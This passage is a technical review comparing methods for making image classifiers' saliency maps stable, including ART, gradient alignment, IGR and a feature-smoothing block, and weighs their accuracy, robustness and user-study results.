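| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| | ImageNette, ResNet-18 | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6 | 96.3 | 70.8 |

### ART between ordinary and adversarial training

ART was more accurate than adversarial training on all five datasets that allow the comparison, by margins ranging from 0.1 points on GTSRB to 7.2 on the bird photographs. Compared with ordinary training, ART lost 5.4 points on CIFAR-10. On the bird photographs, it lost 3.6 points with ResNet-50 but gained 1.6 with a VGG network. It lost at most one point on the other three datasets.

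On CIFAR-10, ART more than doubles the error rate of ordinary training, from 4.7% to 10.2%. On GTSRB, the error rate rises by only about one point, from 0.6% to 1.5%, but this is a larger proportional increase. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so ART's 0.7-point drop in accuracy there amounts to about one more misclassified image.

Chen, Wu and colleagues' losses gave lower clean accuracy than ART. IG-NORM reached 97.02% on GTSRB and 85.29% on Flower, and IG-SUM-NORM reached 95.68% and 82.35%. Their networks were smaller than ART's, so the losses may explain only part of the gap.

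On CIFAR-10, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance brought most of the gain in stability but lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points, and adding the negative example recovered 0.6 points. Even the most accurate variant was 3.6 points less accurate than ordinary training. The perturbed training images could explain this drop, since adversarial training has no attribution term and lost 7.9 points. But adversarial training's search produces different images, and Singh and colleagues did not train on the images from ART's search without the attribution term, so the term's share of the drop is unknown.

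Singh and colleagues also compared ART with two methods designed for robust predictions. JARN, which trains input gradients to resemble images, had 93.9% clean accuracy and 15.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. CURE, which penalises curvature, had 83.1% and 41.4%. ART had 89.84% and 37.73%, so its clean accuracy was well above CURE's and its robustness only slightly lower.

### Images that are neither clean nor attacked

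Clean accuracy shows how well a network will work in practice only if users supply images like those in the test set. Singh and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with 15 kinds of common damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Averaged over the 15 kinds, accuracy was 75.1% with ordinary training, 79.9% with adversarial training and 82.3% with ART. ART's 7.2-point gain over ordinary training on damaged images was larger than its loss on clean ones.

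Accuracy on some corruptions differed widely from the average. Compared with ordinary training, ART raised accuracy from 49.2% to 85.4% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 87.6% to 56.7% on low-contrast images and from 91.6% to 71.0% on foggy ones. Adversarial training also did poorly on low-contrast images (57.9%) and foggy ones (68.8%), so training on perturbed images is a likelier cause than the alignment term. ART would suit a noisy camera but not one often used in fog.

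### One point as a budget

Local gradient alignment lowered clean accuracy by exactly one percentage point on ResNet-18 with both datasets, and by 0.7 points on LeNet. These drops are small partly because Joo and colleagues chose settings only from runs that lost at most one point against ordinary training. A run that lost three points and had much more stable maps could not appear in the table, so we don't know how much accuracy greater stability would take away.

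The rule makes the comparison fairer, but the methods did not all use the full budget. On ImageNet-100, alignment lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy and the Hessian penalty only 0.1. A heavier Hessian penalty may not have improved stability further, or the next setting in the search may have exceeded the limit, in which case a finer search would have narrowed alignment's lead.

The rule chose settings by test accuracy, so the same images were used for both selection and evaluation. With 5,000 images in the ImageNet-100 test set, an accuracy of 78% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. A difference of 0.1 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and even the one-point drop is uncertain.

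The rule compares ART and local gradient alignment most cleanly on LeNet, where ART lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy and alignment lost 0.7. Alignment's maps were more stable under noise, however, and training with ART took 11 times as long. Under Singh and colleagues' own settings, ART lost 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, though with a different network. Much of ART's usual accuracy loss therefore seems to depend on how strongly one trains with it. ATEX gained 1.2 points on LeNet, but its maps were barely more stable than those from ordinary training.

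### IGR and the price of adversarial training

IGR raised clean accuracy in seven of Wang and Kong's nine comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. The increases were at most 0.6 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 2 points on Fashion-MNIST with TRADES and MART.

All nine comparisons start from an adversarially trained network. The study reports no clean accuracy for ordinary training, so the full method's effect on accuracy can't be calculated from its results. The highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IGR is 81.65%, while the ordinary ResNet-18 of Joo and colleagues reached 94.0%, which suggests a drop of about 12 points. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different activation functions and training schedules, but nearly all of the drop comes from the adversarial loss rather than IGR.

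The only decrease in clean accuracy was on Fashion-MNIST with standard adversarial training, where IGR lowered it from 89.75% to 80.98% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 74.69% to 76.79%. This baseline was unusual because it had kept about ten points more clean accuracy than TRADES and MART, and its maps were less stable than those of ordinary training. IGR brought it to about the same clean accuracy as the other two and more than doubled its $\tau$. So IGR seems to preserve clean accuracy only where the adversarial loss has already lowered it.

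### Smoothing feature maps

The 2026 study in the last rows of the table adds no attribution loss. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, three researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology change the network instead. After its first block of layers, they insert a block that smooths the feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces, and then they train the network adversarially. For a feature map $A$, the block computes

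$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

where $G_\sigma$ is a fixed $3\times3$ Gaussian filter that blurs each channel and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ is a learned layer that mixes the channels at each position. The idea is that rapid variation in the feature maps makes the input gradient vary rapidly too.

Their theoretical argument bounds the change in the gradient of a one-unit model by the curvature of its activation function and the size of its weights. The pixel ranking in such a model never changes, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' one-unit example, so the bound is irrelevant to rankings.

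The block also smooths less than its name suggests. The original feature map passes through unchanged, so the output still contains the variation that the filter removes from the blurred copy. The block can only strengthen slow variation relative to fast variation.

For each of three datasets, the researchers trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and an adversarially trained network with the block. The adversarial search took 40 steps on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so each adversarial update takes about 41 units on the first two datasets and about 21 on ImageNette. The block adds almost no compute, and no step needs a second derivative, so memory use should stay close to that of ordinary training. The researchers reported no training times.

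Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points on the two smaller datasets and by 25.5 points on ImageNette. Adding the block changed it by less than half a point on the smaller datasets and lowered it by a further 4.2 points on ImageNette. The adversarially trained ImageNette network is a weak baseline, since it lost that much clean accuracy with a search radius of only $1/255$ and reached just 12.2% accuracy under attack.

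The researchers did not measure $\tau$ or top-$k$ intersection and ran no attribution attack. They measured stability under random noise with SSIM. It rose with adversarial training and rose further with the block, most clearly on ImageNette. They also measured relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so lower is better.

| Plain gradient maps, ROS | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial + Gaussian filter | Adversarial + mean filter |
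|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 |

Adversarial training made ROS worse on every dataset, which the researchers present as a trade-off between sparse maps and stable ones. Part of this could come from how ROS is calculated. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits change less under a small perturbation, so ROS rises even if the map changes as much as before. ROS also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original score, so a sparse map with many scores near zero tends to have a high ROS.

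The Gaussian filter reduced ROS, though not to the level of ordinary training. The mean filter can be used to judge how reliable this reduction is, because the two filters are nearly the same. The Gaussian's standard deviation is set by a formula that gives about 5 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image, so over a $3\times3$ window its weights are within 3% of those of a plain average. Any large difference between the two filters' results is therefore probably chance. On ImageNette the difference is 0.25, more than twice the Gaussian filter's improvement of 0.11 over adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST the Gaussian filter's improvement of 1.35 is well above the difference of 0.39 between the filters. For IG maps on Fashion-MNIST, however, the Gaussian filter improved ROS from 9.19 to 8.56, while the mean filter worsened it to 10.18.

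In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images on a five-point scale. Ratings of trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the block. Ratings of whether the map gave enough information averaged 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33. In a side-by-side choice, 58% picked the map from the network with the block as the easiest to understand, and 15% picked the ordinary network's map.

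The students trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more than those of the ordinary networks, even though the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on clean data in both of the test's datasets. A clearer map can therefore raise people's trust in a less accurate classifier, a drawback that neither compute nor clean accuracy measures.

### Stability from gradient descent alone

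Mehrpanah and colleagues aim for stable attributions through implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to reach certain solutions even though no term in the loss favours them. This approach would avoid computing extra gradients and tuning an attribution weight.

The learning rate is one way in which ordinary training can limit the input gradient. Take a network with a single output, $n$ training images and a squared-error loss, and suppose that training has fitted every image exactly. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can stay at such a solution only if the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights is at most $2/\eta$. At an exact fit, this Hessian is the average over the images of $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top$, so for every training image

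$$\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2n}{\eta}.$$

The weight gradient and the input gradient are linked through the first layer. If that layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the result, then the gradient for $W$ is $v x^\top$ and the input gradient is $W^\top v$. Hence

$$\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\eta}} .$$

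A higher learning rate lowers this limit without adding compute, but the limit is very loose. With 50,000 images and a learning rate of 0.1, the square root is 1,000. The limit also applies only to the length of the gradient at the training images, while the order of the pixels depends on its direction. To produce stable rankings, ordinary training would also have to limit how much that direction changes between neighbouring images.
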